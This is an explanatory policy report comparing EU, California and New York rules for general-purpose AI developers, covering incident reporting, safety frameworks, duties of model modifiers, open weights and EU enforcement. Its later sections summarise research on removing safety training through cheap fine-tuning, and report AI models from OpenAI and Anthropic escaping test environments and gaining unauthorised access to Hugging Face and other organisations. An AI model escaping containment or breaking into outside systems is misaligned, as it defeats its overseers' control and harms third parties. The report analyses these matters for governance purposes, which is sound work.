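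In California, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. In New York, it has 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, but California must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028.

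### Protection for whistleblowers

Regulators get most of their information from developers, so an employee may be the only person who can tell them that a developer's report is false. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or a responsible manager. Developers also can't use contracts to forbid such reports. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, update the employee every month on the investigation, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

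If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to meet the demanding standard of "clear and convincing evidence" to prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The main limitation is that SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered falsified test results would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

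The RAISE Act as amended has no whistleblower clause, so employees in New York depend on general labour law. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and signatories to the Code are expected to tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year.

### The duties side by side

| Duty | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
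|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All general-purpose models, with an open-source exception; authorities see it on request | None | None |
| Information for firms that build on the model | All general-purpose models, with an open-source exception | Basic facts in a public report | Same as California |
| Copyright policy | All general-purpose models | None | None |
| Training data summary | All general-purpose models; public | None in SB 53 | None |
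| Risk assessment and testing | Systemic-risk models | Large developers, under their own frameworks; public summaries | Same as California |
| Safety framework | Through the Code; AI Office sees it | Large developers; public | Large developers; public and "in detail" |
| Security of weights | Systemic-risk models | Large developers describe it in the framework | Same as California |
| Incident reports | Systemic-risk models, "without undue delay"; Code sets 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency |
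| Whistleblowers | General EU directive | Specific protection for safety staff | None in the Act |

Unlike the others, New York also requires a large developer to file a statement identifying its main owners, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the cost of running the new office.

### Release day for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose an American company trains a chatbot with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sells access to it in Europe and California. The company has never trained a model with more compute. The chatbot's training compute is three times the EU threshold for systemic risk but less than a third of California's threshold for frontier models.

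The European work starts before the model exists, because the company can tell from its training plan that it must notify the Commission. On 20,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed, the training run takes about five weeks and passes 10²⁵ FLOP on the twelfth day. By release day in the EU the company needs:

1. the notification, already filed;
2. an authorised representative in the EU, because the company is based elsewhere;
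3. technical documentation that it can hand to the AI Office;
4. documentation for firms that will build on the model;
5. a copyright policy that it has applied to its training data;
6. a training data summary on its website;
7. records of its evaluations and adversarial tests, its risk assessment, and the safeguards it has added;
8. working protection for the weights and the computers that hold them;
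9. a procedure for recording and reporting serious incidents.

If the company has signed the Code's safety and security chapter, it also needs a safety framework and a model report. Otherwise, it needs other evidence that its testing and security are adequate. It can't skip items 3 and 4 by making the model open-source, because the open-source exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

California's SB 53 requires nothing of this company, so whatever its revenue, it doesn't have to publish a framework or a transparency report, or report incidents. But a separate California law, which CalMatters' *SB 53* summarises, requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish documentation about their training data. The company could reuse much of its work on the European summary for this documentation.

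If the company has also trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, it is a frontier developer, but its framework and transparency reports need to cover only the larger model. The whistleblower rules, however, refer to foundation models of any size, so they would protect a safety employee who thought the smaller chatbot posed a catastrophic risk. The chatbot would become a frontier model only if the company trained it with more than 7 × 10²⁵ additional operations, over twice what it has already used.

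### What developers actually disclose

The best measure of openness is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the latest edition of a survey that began in 2023. It scored 13 companies out of 100 on whether they disclosed specific facts about how they built, tested and distributed their flagship models. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled public information on the other six. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle.

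The average had been 58 the year before. Some of the drop may be due to changes in the test, since Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* points out that the 2025 edition was the first to change the criteria. The list of companies also changed. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the compute, energy and carbon emissions from training its model in 2024 but none of them in 2025, although its overall score was still among the best.

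Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and what effects the models have. The EU's data summary should improve disclosure of training data. Developers report compute in the technical file, which only authorities see, and none of the three laws makes them publish how people use their models. Even if developers complied fully, the public would still lack much of this information.

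Developers were more open about their tests, but Wan and colleagues found that they often gave too little detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that information, readers can't rule out that a model scored well only because it had memorised the answers.

Signatories of the Code scored slightly higher than other companies. This is weak evidence that the Code works, since companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign, and most of the difference came from areas such as usage policies. The index is best treated as a baseline because it appeared in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect and the AI Office could enforce the EU duties.

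Safety frameworks did worse. Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. They calculated that a company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

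| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The governance gap is the most telling, because appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor requires no scientific breakthrough. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most promised almost nothing about looking for unforeseen risks.

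These percentages depend on a demanding standard that SaferAI itself helped to develop, so 18% is not necessarily the grade a regulator would give. The study also assessed what the documents promised, and a company's practice may be better or worse. It is harder to dismiss the finding that many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and that some had become weaker over time with no clear explanation.

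The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index is more recent and assesses companies as a whole. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks and governance. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Krishan (2026) reports that Anthropic came first overall and led in five areas. Krishan also reports that the industry failed on "existential safety", meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival, and that companies had reversed some of their earlier red lines. The grades rest on expert judgement and cover safety frameworks in less detail than SaferAI's scores, but they give no sign that companies have stopped weakening their commitments.

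### Paperwork or safety

Critics of AI regulation argue that such duties make companies write documents without making anyone safer, and Kim and Omar made a similar complaint about South Korea's law. The evidence on frameworks partly supports this criticism, and the American laws may make the problem worse by encouraging vague commitments. A large developer breaks SB 53 if it fails to follow its own framework. A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend promising to "consider appropriate measures", which a developer could almost never be found to violate, over promising to stop a release when a test passes a certain score.

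The criticism applies to some duties much more than others. Article 55 directly requires adversarial testing, safeguards and protection of the weights, which are safety work in themselves. Documents for other firms can also prevent harm if those firms learn about a weakness in time to design around it. The copyright policy and data summary serve other purposes and do little for physical safety.

Even the frameworks have more legal weight than they did when they were voluntary. California and New York prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a large developer is following its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This addresses SaferAI's complaint about unexplained weakening. A developer could still weaken its framework, but a protected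 employee could tell the Attorney General if the justification was false.

There is not yet good evidence that these duties have prevented an accident or an attack. The California law has been in force for less than a year, and serious incidents are rare enough that a year without one would prove little. A more practical test is whether a regulator could recognize a careless developer from its documents. Under the Code, the AI Office has a reasonable chance of doing so because it receives the risk assessment as well as the framework. California receives summaries and has no independent auditor to compare them with what the company did. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could ask for the thresholds and test results that most frameworks leave vague.

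## Dividing duties along the supply chain and for open weights

A developer's duties cover the model it trained. Other firms then alter the model, build products on it and use those products in places the developer never sees, so a law also has to settle what those firms owe. Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model, a modifier fine-tunes it on personnel records, a software firm builds the result into a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer buys the tool. EU law divides the work like this:

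| Firm | Legal role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of the model | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary; also risk assessment, security and incident reports if the model has systemic risk |
| Modifier | Usually none, but provider of the modified model if the change is large enough | The same kinds of duty, with documentation limited to the change |
| Software firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Risk management, accuracy, technical documentation, and a check before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements |
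| Employer | Deployer | Following the instructions, human oversight, monitoring, and keeping logs for at least six months |

The duties of the software firm and the employer start in December 2027. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that a firm building on someone else's model has to obtain the developer's documentation and account for the model's known limitations in its own risk management. According to *Governance-as-Code* (2026), the firm has to document only what it controls, such as its own fine-tuning data and any document collection the product searches, and not the developer's training data.

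### Four principles for the split

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, derives this division from four principles:

- **Control.** A firm should prevent the harms that arise from the parts it designs or runs. The developer chooses the training data and the built-in safeguards, while the employer decides who uses the tool and whether a person checks its rankings.
- **Foreseeability.** A firm should guard against the harms it can reasonably expect. A developer can expect some users to ask for malware, and an employer can expect that a ranking tool might discriminate.
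- **Benefit.** Those who profit from AI should pay towards making it safe. A bank that saves money by automating credit decisions should spend some of it on monitoring them.
- **Capability.** A duty should go to a firm with the skill, money and access to carry it out. A small company that fine-tunes a model can test its own narrow use, but it can't retrain the original to remove a flaw.

Benefit is the least useful of these principles for settling a dispute, because every firm in the chain profits. The principles also conflict over open weights, because a developer that releases them still knows more about the model than anyone else but no longer controls the copies. Teichmann thinks control explains why the EU relaxes some duties for open models. A rule based on control alone would reward developers for giving it up, even though they chose to release the weights.

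Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, add an economic argument for duties on developers: one developer can usually fix a flaw more cheaply than a thousand customers can work around it. To help trace faults, they also propose that the developer test the original model on standard benchmarks, that the modifier test its version in the setting where people will use it, and that somebody keep a copy of the original. If the recruitment tool turns out to favour men, an investigator can run the same applications through the saved copy. If the bias appears there too, it probably came from the developer; otherwise, the modifier or the software firm probably introduced it. This comparison would have helped in a case like the UK government's fictional recruitment dispute, but it isn't conclusive, because a model can pass a test and still have a tendency that a little fine-tuning brings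 out.

### Taking on duties without training anything

A company can become responsible for a high-risk system without changing the underlying model. Under the July 2026 text of the law in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then give the new provider documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

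Even then, the new provider and its model supplier must agree in writing on the information and access the new provider needs. The rule exempts people who publish open-source tools, but not developers of open-source general-purpose models. It is hard to see how a developer could sign an agreement with everyone who downloads its weights.

It can also be unclear when a purpose has changed. CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives an example in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A company gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. The HR department still ranks applicants by hand, but some employees use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates. CERRE considers it unclear whether the company has become the provider of a high-risk system, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. Hacker and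 Holweg take the stricter view that a company becomes a provider as soon as its HR department runs a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening, even if a person checks the result.

The strict reading protects applicants, who may miss out on a job because of a bad comparison, whatever the software was sold for. But most employers couldn't carry out the checks the law requires of a provider, because they know too little about how the assistant works. Agents make the question harder, because one with access to a company's files might start comparing candidates as part of a broader task, although nobody deployed it for recruitment. CERRE finds Article 25 poorly suited to this, and in June 2026 the AI Office was still drafting its supply-chain guidelines.

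Risk can also change without any firm changing its role. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one supplier's software to estimate each patient's surgical risk and another supplier's software to monitor patients after the operation. The monitoring software sets its alarms according to the risk score. The first supplier then releases a planned and declared update that recalibrates the score on newer data. This is probably not a substantial modification, and the score may well be more accurate. But the alarms now depend on scores that the second supplier never tested, so its product may get worse even though nobody has altered it.

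### The one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when altering a general-purpose model makes a firm the provider of the altered model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a firm becomes the provider if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

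The Commission made the line relative because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. The usual rule of thumb shows why a ratio deals with this:

modification ÷ original ≈ (6 × parameters × new tokens) ÷ (6 × parameters × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens

Because the number of parameters cancels out, a firm that continues training a whole model exceeds the threshold when it uses more than about a third as many tokens as the developer did. For Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 5 trillion. A software firm that trained it three times on a billion tokens of contracts and judgments would use 3 billion, less than a thousandth of the threshold.

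The EU presumes that a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP has systemic risk. The threshold for a modification of that model is one third of its training compute, or 10²⁵ FLOP. A modification using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of the original compute, falls below the threshold, while one using 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 40%, exceeds it.

If the modifier can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it, the European Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is 10²⁵ ÷ 3, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

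| Modification | Original figure known (line at 10²⁵) | Original figure unknown (line at 3.3 × 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Not a provider | Provider |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Provider | Provider |

The smaller modification therefore brings no model duties if the developer discloses its compute, but may bring all the duties for systemic risk if the developer keeps the figure secret. The gap between the substitute and true thresholds can be much larger for other models, where the substitute is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. If the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true threshold would be 3 × 10²⁴, ninety times higher. The substitute stops modifiers from avoiding duties by claiming not to know the original compute, but it makes them bear the consequences of the developer's secrecy, and training compute is one of the subjects on which developers disclose least.

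A modifier whose changes exceed the threshold has to document only those changes, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the European Commission presumes the new version does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties. The Commission's reason is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of such a large change.

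The rule applies only to outsiders. Orrick notes that further training by the original developer, or on its behalf, never creates a new model. If the developer had used the 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP itself, its existing duties would have continued.

An earlier draft also covered models that reach the systemic-risk threshold in stages. Under it, a modifier would have become a provider if its training took the combined total past 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time. Hacker and Holweg approved of this rule because it stopped companies from avoiding the threshold by dividing the training among themselves. The final rules for modifiers omit it. If one company trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another added 2 × 10²⁴, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵. But the addition would be only 22% of the original, so neither company would have systemic-risk duties based on compute alone.

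The European Commission also treats a firm as a model's provider if it builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU even though the model's developer, based outside Europe, has clearly excluded use there. The firm would then have to document training it had no part in.

The guidelines don't determine who pays compensation, because they don't apply to liability law. Hacker and Holweg argue that a firm that substantially modifies a model becomes its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and may be liable for its defects. Under their broader definition of "substantial", this could include a firm far below the guidelines' one-third threshold.

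### Cheap changes that weaken safety

The European Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the compute threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. The threshold exempts thousands of harmless projects, but it also exempts dangerous ones, because compute poorly predicts how a modification affects a model's safeguards.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) collects evidence that modifying a model can weaken its safeguards. Researchers have removed models' safety training at low cost while leaving most of their abilities intact. One team used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 act on harmful instructions, and got past OpenAI's checks on the training data and on the model's inputs and outputs. Another found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards, so a downstream developer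 may do this without knowing.

Modifiers can also make a model more capable with very little compute. In a 2023 study that Williams and colleagues cite, most of the techniques tested improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. If the original training used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 1% is 3 × 10²³, about a thirtieth of the threshold. Most of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have worked on stronger safeguards since, so the same attacks may fail against the newest models.

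Hacker and Holweg imagine an organisation fine-tuning a model with systemic risk on hate speech from an internet forum. If the modification stays below the one-third threshold, the organisation has no duty to assess the systemic risk of the result. Nobody else has that duty either, because the original developer didn't make the change and a chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system.

The European Commission's general standard might still apply here. A company that trained away a model's refusal to help with weapons would surely have significantly changed the model's systemic risk, however little compute it used. But according to the Commission's FAQ, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that relied on that sentence could fairly complain if the AI Office later applied the broader standard.

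Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold and add "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong. A modifier whose review found a major risk would count as a provider, even if it had used little compute. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would normally pass, but using a source known for hate speech would not. The same review would apply to firms that connect the model to documents without changing its parameters. An ordinary company archive would raise no concern, but a nuclear regulator's files would. This approach fits the evidence better than a compute threshold alone. Its weakness is that modifiers carry out the review themselves and have an obvious interest in finding no major risk.

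Regulators could instead measure how much the model's behaviour has changed, as Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, written for the Commission's research centre. An evaluator could compare the two versions' scores across a range of abilities, or compare their answers question by question. Comparing answers can reveal changes that scores hide, since two versions may both get 90% on a test while failing different questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't propose a threshold, which they consider a matter for law and policy. They also doubt that anyone will soon be able to predict how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model, so a modifier would have to train the model before finding out whether it had become a provider.

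### Options for regulating modifiers

Williams and colleagues, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, compare three policies for the EU and the UK.

A government can regulate modifiers directly, so that it does not have to rely on the developer to act against a company that has removed a safeguard. The number of modifiers makes this difficult. Hugging Face, a website where people share models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000, many of them apparently altered versions of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Compliance costs would fall hardest on small firms, and a modifier that rents a model may not have enough access to find or repair a fault.

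The government could instead make developers responsible for reducing the risks of later modification. Developers could check customers' identities, monitor fine-tuning, and leave a safety margin in their tests for improvements that others might make. There are far fewer developers than modifiers, and several developers already take some of these steps. But a cautious developer might ban modifications, or store its customers' conversations for long periods to prove it was monitoring them. A developer might also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent company to do.

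The third policy is to add no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and negligence law. This costs businesses least, but a court can act only after somebody has been hurt, and the victim may be unable to prove which firm was careless.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now, requiring developers to plan for modifications when governments regulate those developers, and imposing duties directly on modifiers only if harm continues. The direct duties they sketch would apply to a firm that modified an already regulated model and either knowingly altered its safeguards significantly or had other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the developer or much better results on dangerous tasks. The firm would have to register and then show either that the risk was acceptable or that the firm had reduced it. Similarly,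 a company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft must first show that the whole aircraft will still be safe.

This test would catch a removal of safeguards that takes little compute, which the one-third rule misses. Criminals would not register, but the test would give regulators a clear rule to enforce against companies that sell or publish such models. It would have no effect in the UK today, because it applies only to models that the law already regulates and the UK has no such law. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, which became law in 2026, included a narrower offence aimed at AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. That offence depends on what the model is for, regardless of the amount of compute.

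### The EU exemption for open-source models

Many modifiers work with open weights. Publishing the weights doesn't by itself make a model open-source under the AI Act. To qualify for the exemption, according to the European Commission, a model must meet four conditions:

1. The licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it.
2. The developer doesn't charge for any of this, whether directly, through compulsory support contracts, or by offering the model only on a website that carries paid advertising.
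3. The weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model are public.
4. The model doesn't have systemic risk.

A research-only licence fails the first condition, and so does one that requires companies with many users to ask for separate permission. A developer may ask to be credited, sell optional support, or verify who is downloading the model. It may also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate.

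A developer that qualifies can skip both sets of documents and, if it is based outside the EU, doesn't need a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a training data summary, because published weights don't reveal what the developer trained on.

The European Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models contribute to research and economic growth, and that publishing the weights and usage information already provides a high level of transparency. These reasons fit the rule better than Teichmann's explanation that the developer has lost control of the released copies, because a developer doesn't need that control to write a technical file.

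The exemption moves some work to other firms. A company that builds a recruitment tool on an exempt model has the same duties for its high-risk system as any competitor, but it may have only the public information about the model to work from. That information must cover at least the model's inputs, outputs, capabilities and limitations.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The European Commission states only that an open licence is not enough to excuse their developers. The likely reason is that nobody can tell from the weights, which are billions of numbers, whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. Somebody has to test it, and the developer is best placed to do that before release. The duty to secure the model fits open models poorly, however, because it can protect the weights only until the developer publishes them.

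### Why release cannot be undone

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers can withdraw the model the same day. If the weights are open, the developer can delete the download page and the AI Office can order a recall from the market, but neither step removes the copies people already have. Williams and colleagues add that many duties that would work for a hosted model, such as monitoring how customers use it, are impractical for an open one.

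Most useful precautions therefore have to be taken before release. Ordinary safety tests are not enough because they measure the model with its refusals in place, and anyone who downloads it can try to train those refusals away. A developer should have its own testers try this first and judge the model by what it can do afterwards.

### The case for openness

The research on cheap fine-tuning is also an argument for open weights, because some of it used Meta's Llama 2, whose weights outsiders could alter and study without the company's cooperation. Researchers can also use open models to develop better safeguards, and a security company can adapt one to defend its customers' networks.

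Open weights also make firms less dependent on their suppliers. CERRE describes a vendor that significantly changes a recruitment tool's accuracy by replacing the model inside it with a newer version. A firm that runs its own copy can keep the version it has tested for as long as it likes. It can also keep the original for the kind of comparison that Hacker and Holweg recommend, whereas a supplier may retire a hosted model before any dispute begins. Open models can also increase competition, since a company can build on one without buying access from a rival.

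Open weights have real benefits for most models, and for small models those benefits probably far outweigh the risks. The balance is harder to judge for the most capable models, because the benefits build up gradually across many users while a single attacker could do enormous harm. Developers can also try to limit the risks of an open model by leaving the material that worries them most out of its training data.

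Suppose a developer's previous model scored 30% on a hacking test, and its new model would score 90% if the training data included material on cyberattacks. The developer removes that material and publishes a model that scores 80%. In this hypothetical case, the precaution prevents only a sixth of the gain, and an attacker still gets a much better tool than before.

Removing material on cyberattacks from the training data should be harder to reverse than training a model to refuse, because a model that refuses still has the knowledge and an attacker only has to get around the refusal. But much of hacking is ordinary programming and patient problem-solving, which a developer could hardly remove from a model meant for software work. An attacker can also fine-tune the model on public material about cyberattacks. In the EU, hacking someone would be illegal, but the fine-tuning alone would probably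 not make the attacker a provider, because it would probably take far less than a third of the original compute.

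## Checking compliance and enforcing the rules

Most of what a regulator knows about a general-purpose model comes from the company that trained it. A developer might report, for example, that its filters block 99.9% of requests for help with a pathogen, and that its unreleased agents run in an environment they can't leave. An official who doubts this can ask for the supporting records, test the model, or listen to someone who knows it well, such as an employee or an outside evaluator. Since August 2026, the EU has been able to demand the records and access to the model. UK officials mostly depend on the developer's consent.

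### From a request for documents to a fine

The AI Office normally starts by asking for information, though it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. Article 91 of the EU AI Act covers the documents that developers must already keep and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. A formal request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Lawyers may answer for the company, but the company remains responsible for what they write. A false answer is itself an infringement, so a developer that conceals weak filters is worse off than one that admits to them.

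Documents can show that a developer ran a test, but not that the test was any good. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office can therefore evaluate the model itself, after consulting the board of member states, if the information it has gathered is insufficient to check compliance. It can also go straight to testing to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). After an alert, the office has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

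Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for evaluators to have at least as much access as the developer's own employees. This can include the weights, the source code, the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. Such access matters for checking the developer's claim about its filters, because a tester with only the public interface can see whether the filters stop a dangerous request but not how the model would answer without them. Someone who stole the weights would use the model without the filters.

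The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise the developer could read the test questions and train the next version of its model to answer them.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it assesses their independence, it has to consider any contracts they had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible but may be awkward to apply, because the people with the most experience of testing advanced models often gained it by working with the companies that make them. The regulation doesn't automatically bar such people, so the Commission will have to decide how close a connection to allow.

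If the office finds a problem, the Commission can request measures under *Article 93* of the Act. It can request that a developer comply with basic duties, such as documentation, without first evaluating the model. It can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A developer may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The most drastic measures are restricting the model's sale, withdrawing it or recalling it. Although all of these measures are formally "requests", the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

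The Commission can keep a model off the market without waiting for formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears, on a first look at the evidence, to have broken the Act. That would protect European customers from a dangerous product, but it would do much less about a model that the developer uses only in its own laboratory.

To impose a fine, the Commission opens proceedings, sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply. It normally has five years from the infringement to decide, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the limit:

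maximum fine = 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

| Developer | Turnover in the previous year | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| Large company | €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum is a larger share of turnover, such as 7.5% for the start-up in the table. Actual fines could be much lower, because the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer made under the Code of Practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. By comparison, California's Attorney General can seek at most $1 million per violation under SB 53.

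Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 are outside these powers until 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission (2025). Under the Commission's guidelines, further training by the original developer doesn't create a new model, so a company might argue that it still has until 2027 to bring a heavily updated version of a 2024 model into compliance.

### The first test

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and broken into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report of 14 October that Constantin summarises.

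The office had already sent its first requests in August. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes that round, which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had confirmed by early September. The Commission asked selected developers how they prevented people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they gave outside evaluators, what they did about the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. It also sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen didn't name the developers, so it is unclear whether they included OpenAI and Anthropic. In October she told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether models ran in environments they couldn't break out of.

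On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays that the Commission could open them in December or delay the decision until January. The Commission had asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they affected EU-based organisations. A spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. On 6 December the investigations were still in preparation.

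The case has moved fairly quickly for a new regulator whose enforcement powers began in August. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, when the duties for new models had applied for a year but the Commission could not yet fine developers. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Commission can't fine it for the break-in. The larger dispute is whether those duties covered the tests.

### Whether the Act covers testing before release

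The companies' best argument is that Article 2(8) of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Running an agent in a test environment seems to be exactly the kind of activity the legislators meant to exclude. According to Recital 25 in the Act's preamble, the exclusion extends to research aimed at a product, and the Act should not undermine research and development.

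Such a rule also makes practical sense, because a developer has to let a model attempt dangerous things to find out whether it can do them. If every such test brought paperwork and the risk of a fine, a developer might run fewer tests or keep worse records. Even with the exclusion, Article 2(8) requires testing to comply with other EU law, including data protection rules.

The case for applying the EU AI Act to internally deployed models starts with the term "put into service". Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis for Apollo Research, points out that the Act's definition of this term includes supplying a system for the developer's "own use in the Union". On that reading, a model can leave the research stage without any customer seeing it. For example, a company whose engineers use an unreleased agent to write its software would be putting a system into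 service.

The definition refers to systems, but the duties at issue apply to models. Under Recital 97, a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. This doesn't apply to models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission explained in its questions and answers on the Act that this exception doesn't extend to models with systemic risk. The most capable internal models are therefore the most likely to be covered.

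A developer might instead rely on Article 2(6), which permanently exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for "scientific research and development". Pistillo considers this exemption narrow and interprets it by analogy with EU chemicals law, which also separates scientific research from product research. In that law, scientific research uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, while product research can include scaling up a factory process. The AI equivalent of scientific research might be training a small model to misbehave in order to study why it does so. Developing a model to help build a company's next commercial model would be product research.

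The comparison is useful but not binding, since the AI Act doesn't define either kind of research. It could also count against the companies, because an environment that an agent managed to leave is hard to call controlled. A developer could reply that it took reasonable precautions and that no laboratory is perfect.

Even on Pistillo's reading, Article 2(8) still exempts research and testing before a model's first internal use, so whether it applies depends on what each model was doing when it escaped. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's technical report as finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI's staff already relied on that model for other work, the Commission could argue that it was in service. If they had only tested it, the exemption would probably apply. The Commission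 would also have to show that European staff used the model or that people in the EU used its output, because a model that employees use only in California isn't in use "in the Union".

The Commission has another argument that avoids some of these difficulties. The Code of Practice interprets the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk as covering a model's whole life, including development before release. If a developer later sells the model in Europe, the Commission could treat an earlier escape as evidence that the developer assessed the risks badly. Bloomberg's sources seem to have meant something similar when they suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This is probably the Commission's stronger argument, but it is of little use against a model that never reached the market.

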